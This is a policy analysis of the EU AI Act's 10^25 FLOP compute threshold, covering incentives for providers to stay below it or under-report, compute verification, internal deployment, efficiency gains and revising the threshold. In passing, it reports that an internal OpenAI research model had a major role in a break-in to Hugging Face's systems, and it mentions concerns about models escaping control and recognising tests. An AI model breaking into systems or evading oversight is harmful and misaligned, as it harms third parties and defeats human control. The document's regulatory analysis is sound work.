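In its February note, the Commission gave new systemic-risk criteria low priority, although LexisNexis reports that it was uncertain whether this ruled out adopting them in 2026. The Commission has since adopted the note's top priority, an act on the procedure for enforcing the GPAI rules. The text on EUR-Lex covers model evaluations by independent experts and the proceedings that can lead to fines. Without new criteria, the Commission can still designate models under Annex XIII as it stands.

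The Commission has focused on the leading developers. Euronews published *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* in October 2026, and in November *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. The scientific panel held a special meeting on 9 October about models escaping human control, the difficulty of monitoring them, and self-improving AI. The leading developers' newest models are almost certainly above 10^25 FLOP, so the Commission can supervise them without designating them.

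## Limiting the incentive to stay below the line

A provider that adds 2% more training to a model at 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP crosses the threshold. The model barely changes, but the provider takes on five extra duties, from notifying the European Commission to protecting the model against theft. If the model is open source, the provider also loses its exemptions. A provider near the threshold can avoid these consequences lawfully, by arranging its work so that less compute counts, or unlawfully, by reporting less compute than it used.

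### When staying below pays

Suppose that each doubling of a model's training compute raises the provider's profit by €20 million, after it has paid for the chips. If the provider stops just short of 10^25 FLOP, it saves the cost of the duties but gives up the profit from the rest of the planned run:

Profit lost = €20 million × log₂(planned compute ÷ 10^25)

The logarithm counts the doublings between the threshold and the plan. All the amounts here are invented.

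| Planned compute (FLOP) | Profit lost by stopping | Net gain if the duties cost €5 million | Net gain if the duties cost €50 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 × 10^25 | €3 million | €2 million | €47 million |
| 1.5 × 10^25 | €12 million | −€7 million | €38 million |
| 3 × 10^25 | €32 million | −€27 million | €18 million |
| 10^26 | €66 million | −€61 million | −€16 million |
| 5 × 10^26 | €113 million | −€108 million | −€63 million |

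If the duties cost €5 million, staying below the line is worthwhile only for developers planning to use up to about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. If they cost €50 million, it is worthwhile up to about 5.7 × 10^25. A developer at the frontier would lose too much by stopping at the line, so the incentive is strongest for mid-sized developers whose planned models are a little above it. Legislators could reduce the jump in costs by spreading the duties over several thresholds, but each threshold would then create a smaller incentive to stay below it.

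A provider doesn't have to give up any capability to under-report, so the only deterrent is the penalty. For a provider with a turnover below €500 million, the maximum fine is €15 million. If under-reporting saves €5 million, the Commission would have to catch more than one such provider in three, and impose the maximum fine each time, to make complying cheaper than under-reporting. If the duties cost €50 million, under-reporting would be cheaper even if the provider were sure to be fined. The Commission's power to take a model off the market is a stronger threat to such a provider.

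### French firms with 49 employees

Economists have studied this behaviour among French firms, which face many extra labour law obligations once they have 50 employees, including a works council and a health and safety committee. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, found far more firms with 49 employees than with 50. They concluded that some productive firms stayed small to avoid the obligations, which they estimated to be equivalent to a 2.3% tax on labour. In a simpler version of their model, a 1% tax and a tiny fixed cost are enough to leave no firms with 50 to 59 employees.

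Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022) challenged this interpretation in *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees*. The spike appeared in figures from firms' own tax returns, but it disappeared when the researchers recalculated each firm's size from payroll records, which are hard to falsify and carry heavy fines for errors. The share of firms declaring too few employees rose from about 50% to 70% at the threshold. Firms with 50 employees were especially likely to leave out one, and those with 51 to leave out two. Works councils also followed the declared size. About 25% of firms just below the threshold had one or were trying to elect one, compared with 60% just above it.

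Garicano and colleagues had tested their results against possible evasion and considered them robust, so the two teams disagree about how much the law really held firms back. But the payroll records are strong evidence that the spike itself came from misreporting. Askenazy and colleagues explain that a firm's legal headcount is hard to calculate and isn't public, and that a false declaration carried little risk.

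Training compute is also difficult to calculate, and most leading developers keep it secret. A false declaration is riskier for an AI provider, since the Commission can fine providers for giving misleading information and has only a few dozen companies to watch. Still, the French case suggests that a regulator should check the reported figures before concluding that a threshold is leading developers to use less compute.

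### No public case among AI providers

As of early December 2026, there is no public evidence that any provider has deliberately kept a model below a compute threshold. *The Limits of Thresholds*, a policy paper from the language model company Cohere, warns that developers could have an incentive to "game compute thresholds", but this is a prediction.

The lack of evidence is only mildly reassuring. The French spike is visible because the data covers thousands of firms and gives an exact number for each. Perhaps 70 models have passed 10^25 FLOP, and outside estimates of their compute based on test scores are off by a factor of 2.2 on average. With errors that large, nobody outside the companies could tell a cluster of models at 9 × 10^24 FLOP from models spread between 5 × 10^24 and 2 × 10^25.

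Many developers also have good commercial reasons to use less compute. The law firm Pinsent Masons expects DeepSeek's example to encourage others to look for ways to cut costs by training with less compute. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B is probably below the EU's threshold, but its design also makes it cheap to run, which is enough to explain the choice. A developer that only wants to save money has no particular reason to stop near 10^25 FLOP, and would make the same choice if the threshold were somewhere else. The AI Office would probably need the company's planning documents to establish the motive for a single model, and building a smaller model to avoid the duties would not in itself break the law.

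### Where the pressure falls

Erben and colleagues warn that every definition of cumulative compute gives developers an incentive to choose designs that technically comply but defeat the purpose of the count. If the rules leave out one kind of computation, developers have a reason to do more of it.

The definition of a provider creates similar pressure when several companies contribute to a model, because each may contribute too little to become responsible for the result. The definition of a finished model also creates pressure, because it determines whether an update adds to the old model's count or starts a new count.

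These three questions affect the size of the count or who is responsible for it. A company can also try to avoid the rules altogether by keeping a model off the market and using it only in-house.

### Models that stay inside the company

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download. OpenAI later reported that a research model available only inside the company had "the broadest confirmed role in the incident". *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) uses the case to argue that companies can't assume the AI Act doesn't apply to models they never release.

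The Act's wording gives companies some grounds for that assumption. Article 2 covers providers that place a GPAI model on the market. It also covers providers that put an AI system into service, which includes supplying the system "for own use in the Union", but it does not mention putting a model into service. The definition of a GPAI model also excludes models that a developer uses for research, development or prototyping before release.

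*Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) argues from Recital 97 that the Act can cover even models used only in-house. To get useful work from a model, a company usually connects it to tools, data and other software, which makes it part of an AI system. When staff start using that system, the company has arguably put it into service for its own use. Under the recital, a model that its provider has built into such a system "should be considered to be placed on the market", so the provider's duties for the model would apply. Pistillo adds that on the opposite reading, the Act would oddly cover in-house systems built on weaker, specialised models but not those built on the most capable ones.

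This argument depends heavily on a recital, which can't override an article. The recital also makes an exception for "purely internal processes" that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. A model that writes code for a company's public chatbot probably wouldn't qualify, but one that only summarises staff meetings might.

Article 2(6) also exempts models that a company develops and uses "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Pistillo reads this narrowly. A general model that also helps the company's lawyers has more than one purpose, and Recital 25 treats product research separately from scientific research. The hardest case is a model that a company uses only to develop its next models. If the company intends to sell those models, the work looks more like product research, but the Act doesn't define either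 type of research.

A company whose staff use a model only in California could also argue that this use is not "own use in the Union". California's law, by contrast, expressly requires large frontier developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from internal use of their models.

If a company does release the model later, the Act's duties cover its whole lifecycle, including the time before release. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it. The legal uncertainty is therefore greatest for models a company never intends to release, and outsiders may not know these models exist. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, considers the Hugging Face incident reportable under the Act but warns that future incidents may not be.

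### Checking what providers report

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found that the EU, the United Kingdom, and the United States under the 2023 executive order all lacked an independent technical way to verify a developer's reported compute. The available checks all have gaps, and most detect large discrepancies better than small ones.

Counting computation by default, as Erben and colleagues recommend, gives developers fewer ways to keep work out of the total. The Commission's exceptions, such as the one for public synthetic data, still leave them some ways to do so.

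The AI Office could compare the hardware and architecture estimates with each other and with a third estimate based on electricity use, since providers must already document their energy consumption. Erben and colleagues would treat a more than tenfold gap between estimates as evidence of a breach, because honest estimates can differ by a factor of two. That test would expose a provider that reported 10^24 FLOP for a run of 2 × 10^25, but not one that reported 9 × 10^24 for a run of 1.2 × 10^25. If AI providers behave like the French firms, small understatements are more likely. A provider could also falsify the inputs to every estimate so that the estimates agree.

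Without needing any secret information, the AI Office could estimate compute from test scores, as Epoch AI does, and investigate any model that does much better than its reported compute would predict. But efficient training and under-reporting look the same from outside, and models that recognise tests add some uncertainty, so a high score would be a reason to question the provider, not proof of a breach.

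Cloud companies already record how many chips each customer uses, for how long, and how those chips are connected. Using tens of thousands of chips on a fast network for several weeks suggests a large training run. Ansari rates these records as usable today and cites software that identified AI training with 95% accuracy, although nobody has systematically tested the software against customers who disguise their work. The records give only an upper limit on the size of a run, because a customer may use the same chips for other things. They are also less independent when the developer and the cloud company belong to the same group, as at Google.

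*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes going further by requiring cloud companies to verify the identity of their largest customers, as banks do. This would help find undeclared training runs. A customer could still divide its work among several cloud companies, so the companies would need to share information.

The 2023 executive order required companies to report clusters with a theoretical peak above 10^20 operations per second. At 40% utilisation, such a cluster would reach 10^25 FLOP in about three days. A map of these clusters would show who could train a model above the threshold, but not who had done so. Counters built into the chips could show this more directly. Ansari reports that H100 chips already have some, but their makers designed them to find faults, not to resist tampering. Purpose-built counters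 would take an estimated 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread.

**Whistleblowers.** An employee who knows the true figure can expose a false report even if all the estimates agree. Article 87 of the Act applies the EU's whistleblower directive to people who report breaches. The protection is probably weakest for employees outside the EU, where many of the leading developers are based.

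The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk, which makes staying below it less rewarding. But designation isn't retroactive, so a provider that lawfully stays below the threshold avoids the duties for months even if the Commission later designates its model. A provider that conceals a model above the threshold gets no such delay.

### What the Commission can do now

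The Commission has most of the powers it needs to question providers, but few over the companies that supply their chips.

| Measure | Commission's power in December 2026 | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Demand a provider's compute records and calculations | Yes | A way to verify them independently |
| Evaluate a model | Yes, since August 2026 | Enough specialist staff |
| Obtain two compute estimates | Yes, by requesting the data in individual cases | A rule requiring both from every provider |
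| Receive protected reports from whistleblowers | Yes | Possibly stronger protection for AI employees |
| Designate a model below 10^25 FLOP | Yes | Published examples and clear criteria |
| Obtain customer records from cloud companies | Unclear | Probably new law, and cooperation from other countries |
| Make cloud companies identify large customers | Unclear | Probably new law, and cooperation from other countries |
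| Make companies report large clusters | No general power | New law |

According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, the detailed rules on evaluations took effect on 10 August 2026 and cover how providers must give access to a model. The law firm CMS reported that the draft allowed the Commission to require access to source code, model parameters and the computers hosting the model. Such access could help verify a model's size, an input to the architecture estimate. It would reveal less about how long the provider trained the model.

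Staffing limits how often the AI Office can use these powers. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* describes candidates taking other jobs while waiting for their applications to progress. The Office can hire only EU citizens and is under pressure to balance nationalities, which slows recruitment further.

New powers over cloud companies would have limited effect without help from other governments, because about three quarters of data centres are outside Europe. Until other governments agree to help, Erben and colleagues suggest a voluntary scheme in which model providers ask their cloud companies for usage records and submit them as proof of compliance. Providers that report figures just below the threshold would benefit most from submitting these records, and the AI Office could first check those that don't.

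## Allowing for efficiency gains and compute spent after training

A developer can end up below a compute threshold without trying to avoid it. Researchers keep improving training methods and data, so building a model with a given level of ability takes less compute each year. Users can also get more out of a finished model by running it for longer, which adds nothing to its training compute. The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP has stayed the same since December 2023, but a model trained with that much compute can now do far more.

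### The halving-time formula

Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a developer obtains from a given amount of training compute. Researchers often express its growth as a halving time, the number of months in which the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by half. If that capability takes C₀ FLOP at the start and the halving time is h months, then after t months it takes:

C(t) = C₀ ÷ 2^(t/h)

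The most widely used estimate of h comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They put it at about eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14. By December 2026, 36 months had passed since the EU's negotiators agreed on their threshold, which is four and a half halvings:

10^25 ÷ 2^(36/8) = 10^25 ÷ 22.6 ≈ 4.4 × 10^23 FLOP

The result depends heavily on the halving time:

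| Halving time | Halvings in 36 months | Compute for the same capability (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 7.2 | 7 × 10^22 |
| 8 months | 4.5 | 4 × 10^23 |
| 14 months | 2.6 | 2 × 10^24 |

Even at the slowest rate, a developer would now need about a sixth of the threshold to match what 10^25 FLOP achieved in late 2023. At the fastest rate, it would need less than 10^23 FLOP, the Commission's indicative figure for counting a model as GPAI.

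The same formula also converts current compute into its equivalent at an earlier date. With a halving time of eight months, 10^25 FLOP in December 2026 achieves what would have taken 2.3 × 10^26 FLOP three years earlier. Researchers call the larger figure effective compute.

To estimate the halving time, Ho and colleagues compared how well 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 predicted text from Wikipedia and another standard collection. They started with a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's error from its number of parameters and amount of training data. They then assumed that each parameter and each token of training data became more effective at a steady yearly rate, and found the rates that best fitted the results.

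This method covers only pre-training and assumes that all developers have equally good techniques at any given time. Developers with better techniques may also buy more compute, which makes the effects of the two hard to separate. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, whose author led the 2024 study, describes the researcher Parker Whitfill's argument that progress could have been as much as nine times slower. It calls this argument "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

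### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

Most newer estimates are higher. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) compares models within the Llama and Qwen families and estimates about 3.5-fold progress a year. Ho and colleagues also found faster progress than before in their 2025 work on combining benchmarks, and Epoch AI gives their main result as sixfold a year. Epoch AI's own best guess, which includes post-training, is tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold.

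The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives the highest estimates. For each level of capability, it tracks the least compute any developer had used to reach that level by each date. The median trend is a 16-fold reduction a year, and a weighted average is 60-fold.

| Estimate | Reduction per year | Halving time | Equivalent of 10^25 FLOP after 36 months |
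|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | About 3-fold | 8 months | 4 × 10^23 |
| *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* | 3.5-fold | 6.6 months | 2 × 10^23 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6-fold | 4.6 months | 5 × 10^22 |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10-fold | 3.6 months | 1 × 10^22 |
| MIRI, median | 16-fold | 2.9 months | 2 × 10^21 |
| MIRI, weighted average | 60-fold | 2 months | 5 × 10^19 |

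The bottom row can't be right as a three-year trend. One H100 chip running at half its peak speed performs 5 × 10^19 operations in just over a day, and nobody can train a model as good as the best of late 2023 with that little compute. Trend lines in this kind of analysis often rest on a handful of models. Epoch AI points out that GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. If that monthly rate continued for a year, efficiency would improve 240-million-fold.

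A small model, Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B, gives a more useful check. It scores at least as high as GPT-4 on Epoch AI's capability scale and uses 3 billion parameters per token. If Alibaba trained it on 36 trillion tokens, the most in any of the Commission's examples, its training compute was about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP, or 1/32 of the estimate for GPT-4. The compute needed to match GPT-4 would then have halved five times in at most 40 months, which implies efficiency gains of at least about threefold a year. The true rate could be higher, since the Qwen model may be well ahead of GPT-4, but the calculation depends on a guess about the amount of training data.

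Researchers have not settled on a figure. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, gives a range of threefold to 60-fold a year, while *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) still uses the 2024 halving time of 8.4 months.

This uncertainty is a problem for any law based on effective compute. Heim and Koessler consider effective compute a better guide to risk than raw compute, but much harder to measure. Relative to the methods of December 2023, a model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP in December 2026 would have an effective compute of 3 × 10^25 FLOP if the halving time is 14 months, but 7 × 10^26 FLOP if it is five months. The provider could not tell from these estimates whether it had crossed a threshold of 10^26 FLOP.

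### Whether the gains depend on scale

The halving-time formula assumes that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in a small training run as in a large one. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption by training small models with and without various improvements.

Most changes individually cut compute by less than half. Their savings also overlapped, so all the changes together cut compute 7.9-fold compared with an older design called the LSTM, rather than the 21.7-fold predicted by multiplying the separate savings.

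The switch from the LSTM to the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, was different because its benefit grew with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a modern Transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated these results to much larger training runs and concluded that this switch and a better balance between model size and training data together accounted for 88% of the gains they could explain, measured on a logarithmic scale.

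Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* converts the results into halving times. The halving time is about seven months, close to the 2024 estimate, if compute grows as it did historically, and about 13 months if compute stays at 10^18 FLOP. Most of the progress at that fixed level comes from a single change, the switch to the Transformer.

If this is right, the formula overstates how quickly developers with very little compute gain new capabilities. Big developers gain most from new methods, so training compute should remain a reasonable way to identify the leading developers. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme version of this view, in which better algorithms help only when there is enough compute to use them, and capabilities stop improving if compute stops growing.

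The evidence is weaker for models near the legal thresholds. The largest Transformer in the scaling experiments had 29 million parameters, and Epoch AI notes that the projections extend about five orders of magnitude beyond the experiments. The experiments also left out better data and post-training, which may explain much of the recent progress, since Epoch AI wrote in February 2026 that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. The relevant comparison for the EU is between runs of 10^23 and 10^25 FLOP, and nobody has published a controlled experiment at that scale.

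### Old abilities spread while the leaders move ahead

Efficiency gains let more developers build models with abilities that only the leading developers' models had before. They also let the leading developers build more capable models with the same compute.

The cost of matching an older model can fall quickly. Heim and Koessler estimated that 10^25 operations cost $7 million. If the computation needed for the same capability halves every eight months, that cost would fall to about $310,000 after three years, even if the price of computation stayed the same. Erben and colleagues cite evidence that computation becomes about 1.35 times cheaper each year, which would reduce the cost to roughly $150,000. A university department or a small company could afford that, although it would also need skilled staff and good data.

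Leading developers benefit from the same methods and have usually used the savings to train larger models. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the compute used for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. Combined with a threefold annual gain in efficiency, this increases effective compute about 15-fold a year.

The spread of old abilities is a problem for a law aimed at a fixed danger, but not for one aimed at the most advanced models, as long as the leaders stay above the line. The invented model B took 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train and can help an amateur make a biological weapon. With a halving time of eight months, another developer could match B with 10^25 FLOP after eight months and with 2.5 × 10^24 after two years. The model trained with 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP would be as dangerous as B, but its provider would not have to notify the Commission, however much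 the leaders had increased their own compute in the meantime.

### From DeepSeek-V3 to Kimi K3

DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, showed how close to the frontier a model below the EU's threshold could come. It is a mixture-of-experts model that uses 37 billion parameters for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

DeepSeek trained V3 with a third of the compute set by the threshold. Yet V3 scores higher on Epoch AI's scale than Llama 3.1-405B, which Meta had released five months earlier after using more than eleven times as much compute. DeepSeek then trained V3 further to make the reasoning model R1. Erben and colleagues report that this later training took about 20% of R1's compute budget. If pre-training was the other 80%, R1's total was about 4.1 × 10^24 FLOP, still well below the threshold.

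The Chinese company Moonshot AI followed with a model of similar size. Its technical report, *Kimi K2* (2025), lists 32 billion active parameters and 15.5 trillion training tokens, which works out to about 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP for pre-training.

Moonshot's next generation is much larger. Yicai's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* reports that Kimi K3, released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses 104 billion of them for each token. Its successor has the same total, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*. Moonshot does not appear to have published the number of training tokens for either, so there is no firm compute estimate. But the architecture formula shows how many tokens K3 would need to reach each threshold:

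| Training tokens | K3's pre-training compute (FLOP) | Position |
|---|---|---|
| 15.5 trillion, as for Kimi K2 | 9.7 × 10^24 | Just below the EU's threshold |
| 16 trillion | 1.0 × 10^25 | At the EU's threshold |
| 36 trillion | 2.2 × 10^25 | Above the EU's threshold |
| 160 trillion | 1.0 × 10^26 | At the threshold in California, New York and South Korea |

K3 is probably above the EU's threshold. Even if Moonshot trained it on no more data than it used for K2, later training would only have to add about 3% more compute to exceed the threshold. If K3.1 Pro uses as many parameters per token as K3, it is probably above the threshold too. Both are probably well below 10^26 FLOP, even though Moonshot was one of only three developers with a model within seven points of the leader on Epoch AI's scale in July.

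Efficient training therefore didn't keep Moonshot below the EU's threshold for long. In about a year, the company more than tripled the number of parameters its models use per token. The leading American developers had similarly used their own efficiency gains to scale up their models.

### Compute that the threshold misses or counts poorly

Training compute was a better guide to capability when nearly all of it went into one long pre-training run. Developers can now improve results in several other ways, and the legal rules for counting compute treat each one differently.

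#### Longer reasoning

At two operations per parameter for each token, a model with 100 billion active parameters needs 10^14 FLOP to write a 500-token answer. Reasoning for 50,000 tokens before answering takes 10^16 FLOP. Making a thousand such attempts and choosing the best takes 10^19 FLOP, which a server with eight H100 chips could perform in under an hour at half its peak speed. The answer may improve a great deal, but the model's training compute is the same in all three cases.

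Ansari suggests that a capability requiring 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers immediately might require only 10^24 in one that reasons at length or makes many attempts. These figures are illustrative rather than measured, and the reduction in training compute must vary by task. Repeated attempts help most when a correct answer is easy to recognise, for example by running a program to see whether it works.

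Barnett notes that if dangerous results require a great deal of inference compute, only people with large clusters will be able to obtain them. This would reassure regulators worried about amateurs more than those worried about hostile states.

#### Reinforcement learning

The Commission's count includes most of the compute used for reinforcement learning, but an operation spent on reinforcement learning may improve a model much more than one spent on pre-training. Epoch AI reports that early reasoning models achieved roughly a tenfold gain in efficiency on some science and mathematics benchmarks.

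In 2024 Heim and Koessler recommended leaving post-training compute out of the count, partly because it was usually about 1% of pre-training compute and rarely more than 14%. They knew that post-training could improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. R1's 20% share has weakened their argument that post-training uses little compute, but not their point that it can greatly improve a model. A model trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP in total, a fifth of it on well-chosen reinforcement learning, could outperform one trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP of pre-training and little else.

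#### Distillation

A small student model can keep much of a large teacher model's ability. According to Epoch AI, DistilBERT, an early student model, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities and took only 3% as much compute to train.

Studies of efficiency usually leave out the compute used to train the teacher model, which makes distillation look like a huge efficiency gain. The Commission also leaves this compute out of the student model's total. Estimates that include distilled models, which show faster efficiency gains, may therefore be more relevant for predicting which models will fall below the legal threshold than estimates that cover only better algorithms.

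Distillation has less effect on which models are the most capable, because a student model mostly acquires abilities that its teacher already has. It is mainly a problem for a rule meant to cover every model with a particular dangerous ability.

#### Teams of agents

An AI agent is a model connected to tools that let it carry out a task over many steps. A company can run many agents at once and have them divide a project, check each other's work and combine the results. If a thousand agents each process 10 million tokens with the 100-billion-parameter model above, they use 2 × 10^21 FLOP of inference compute and add nothing to the model's training compute.

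The AI Act classifies individual models, so it is an awkward fit for teams of AI agents. A team may combine models from several providers, each below the compute threshold, with software written by another company. No provider's compute count would reflect what the team can do. Compute used to train a model to cooperate with other agents would count toward that model's total, since the training changes its parameters.

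Adding more agents doesn't always increase output proportionately. A July 2026 study listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress* concludes that even millions of automated researchers could be held back by the difficulty of dividing up and recombining their work. How much a team of agents adds to a model's abilities will depend on the task, so it is hard to express as a number of operations.

### Thresholds that leave inference out

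None of the threshold regimes that Ansari compared in September 2026, including the United Kingdom's voluntary approach, bases any duty on inference compute. The same appears to be true of California, New York and South Korea, because their thresholds count training compute.

No amount of inference compute automatically places a model in the systemic-risk class, but inference can still matter when a provider evaluates a systemic-risk model or when the Commission considers whether to designate a model as having systemic risk.

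Erben and colleagues defend leaving inference compute out of a threshold for model developers because companies further down the chain choose how to run a model. This reasoning fits cases where a customer builds an elaborate system around another company's model. It is less convincing for reasoning models, because the developer trains them to reason at length and often decides how long they can do so.

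Counting inference compute toward the threshold would create other problems. The compute for a single answer varies with the user's request, so it isn't a fixed property of the model. The total across all users mainly measures popularity. Suppose the invented model C uses 50 billion parameters per token and each of its 60 million monthly users asks for 30 answers of 1,000 tokens. That takes 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP a month, so the total would pass 10^25 FLOP in less than five years even if C became no more capable.

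Other proposals would supervise inference directly. Ansari assesses 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict the use of models, and finds that commercial providers already use the basic technology for 15 of them. One idea is to extend identity checks from companies that rent training clusters to customers who buy large amounts of inference. This would be harder than checking training customers, because inference consists of a vast number of small requests, and monitoring them would intrude on users' privacy.

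These measures also depend on a company controlling access to the model, so they offer little protection once people can download it. Ansari finds that further training can remove safeguards built into the model itself. He rates none of the 20 measures as adequate against a well-resourced state that runs its own models.

It would be more practical to account for inference in capability tests. The AI Office could require a provider to test its model with as much reasoning time, as many attempts and as large a team of agents as a determined user could afford. The Office would have to update these amounts as inference became cheaper, but it would not have to convert inference into an equivalent amount of training compute.

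### Two ways a compute threshold could fail

Erben and colleagues described two developments that could undermine compute thresholds. Developers could stop building larger base models and instead improve existing ones through post-training, which would raise capabilities while adding little to total compute. Efficiency could also improve faster than training compute grows.

#### Cheap improvements to existing models

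Erben and colleagues thought this would make compute thresholds useless, but saw no sign of it. The evidence is now mixed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that OpenAI likely trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, although GPT-5 does better on a range of benchmarks. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI did this by doing more post-training on a smaller model.

So capability has risen at least once without a rise in total training compute. But OpenAI did it by using more compute for post-training, which the EU's count includes, and Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to use more total compute again. Moonshot also returned to larger models after Kimi K2. The EU's threshold came closest to failing outright with DeepSeek-R1, which was one of the stronger models of early 2025 but used about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. It shows that a model can come near the frontier while staying below the threshold, but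 one such model isn't enough to show that capability is no longer linked to training compute.

#### Efficiency that outpaces compute

Erben and colleagues considered this the more pressing challenge. In 2025 they believed that training compute, growing four- to fivefold a year, was still increasing faster than efficiency, but they stressed how uncertain the measurements were. The 2024 estimate of threefold efficiency gains supports their view, while the newer estimates of sixfold and tenfold exceed the growth in compute.

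Epoch AI's interval runs from twofold to fiftyfold. If its uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, there is roughly a 70% chance that efficiency is improving more than fivefold a year. Growth in compute may also have slowed, since Grok 4, from July 2025, was still the largest known training run in September 2026.

Efficiency growth has therefore probably overtaken compute growth since 2025, but the evidence is too weak for a regulator to rely on. The comparison matters less for a law aimed at a fixed danger, because any positive rate of efficiency improvement will eventually let developers reach a dangerous capability with less compute than a fixed threshold, even if compute grows faster.

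Better measurements would require experiments at a scale that few researchers can afford. Erben and colleagues ask whether the authorities enforcing the Act could pay for targeted experiments that remove one improvement at a time and measure how much more compute the model then needs. A run of 10^23 FLOP would cost about $70,000 at Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices, so a modest series would cost less than training a single model at the EU's threshold.

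## Revising the threshold

The EU's legislators expected the figure of 10^25 FLOP to go out of date, so they gave the European Commission the power to change it without a new law. Three years after the negotiators agreed on the figure, the Commission has not used that power. Governments, companies and researchers have all asked for a change, but some reasons for changing the figure support raising it and others support lowering it.

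### What the Commission must do and what it can change

In the European Commission's consolidated text, Article 51(3) requires the Commission to amend the thresholds by delegated act "when necessary, for these thresholds to reflect the state of the art". A delegated act changes specified details of a law without the full legislative procedure.

Article 51(3) requires the Commission to change the threshold when necessary but lets the Commission judge when that is. In 2015, in a case brought by Sweden, the EU's General Court ruled that the Commission had broken the law by failing to adopt a delegated act on hormone-disrupting chemicals by a legal deadline. Article 51(3) sets no deadline, so a similar case over the compute threshold would be much harder to win.

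The article lists two developments that might justify changing the threshold, "algorithmic improvements" and "increased hardware efficiency". Better algorithms are a reason to lower it, because developers can reach a given ability with less compute. More efficient chips make large training runs cheaper, so more models cross the threshold, which is a reason to raise it.

The Commission can therefore raise or lower the threshold. It can also add benchmarks and indicators under Article 51(3), and update the designation criteria in Annex XIII under Article 52(4). But according to LexisNexis, delegated acts can only add to or amend the "non-essential elements" of a law. The Commission almost certainly could not use one to rewrite the definition of systemic risk, remove the duties in Article 55, or turn the presumption into a fixed rule like California's. An exemption for companies with low revenue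 would probably need new legislation too.

*Chapter XI* of the Act, as *Chapter XI* on artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces it, sets out the procedure in Article 97:

1. The Commission consults experts from every member state. It normally also publishes a draft for four weeks of public comment.
2. It adopts the act and sends it to the European Parliament and the Council at the same time.
3. Parliament and the Council have three months to object, and either can extend the period by another three. They can block the act but not amend it.
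4. The act enters into force if neither objects, or sooner if both say that they won't.

Under the EU treaties, an objection needs a majority of all members of Parliament or a qualified majority of member states in the Council. France and Germany could not block an act by themselves.

The Commission holds this power until August 2029. The power then renews automatically for another five years unless Parliament or the Council objects. Either institution can also revoke it at any time, though acts already in force would stand.

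If the Commission took four months to prepare an act, the whole process would last between seven and ten months. If the largest training runs kept growing four- to five-fold a year, they would grow between 2.2-fold and 3.8-fold in that time. A threshold that was right when the Commission began drafting would be out of date by the time it took effect, so the Commission would have to base it on how large it expected training runs to be by then.

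Changing the threshold would also require transitional rules in the delegated act, because Article 51(3) has no rule for models between the old figure and the new one. After an increase, these models would lose the presumption of high-impact capabilities, but any that had such capabilities would still be classified as having systemic risk under Article 51(1)(a). The change would also affect companies that modify a systemic-risk model of unknown compute, because the Commission's substitute figure for them is a third of the threshold. If the threshold rose to 10^26 FLOP, that figure would rise from 3.3 × 10^24 to 3.3 × 10^25.

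### Why the pressures oppose each other

In December 2023, the largest known training run was Gemini 1.0 Ultra's, at 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and the EU's new threshold was a fifth of that, 10^25. Epoch AI now puts the largest known run, Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10^26. Two ways of preserving the original rule now give thresholds more than 200 times apart. Keeping the threshold at a fifth of the largest run would raise it to 10^26, while keeping it at the same level of ability would lower it to about 4 × 10^23, using the eight-month halving time from the previous section.

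The choice between them depends on whether the law targets the most advanced models or a fixed level of danger. The wording of Article 51(3) favours the first, because a threshold that reflects "the state of the art" follows the leading models. Under that wording, it would be harder to justify lowering the threshold substantially to keep old abilities under supervision.

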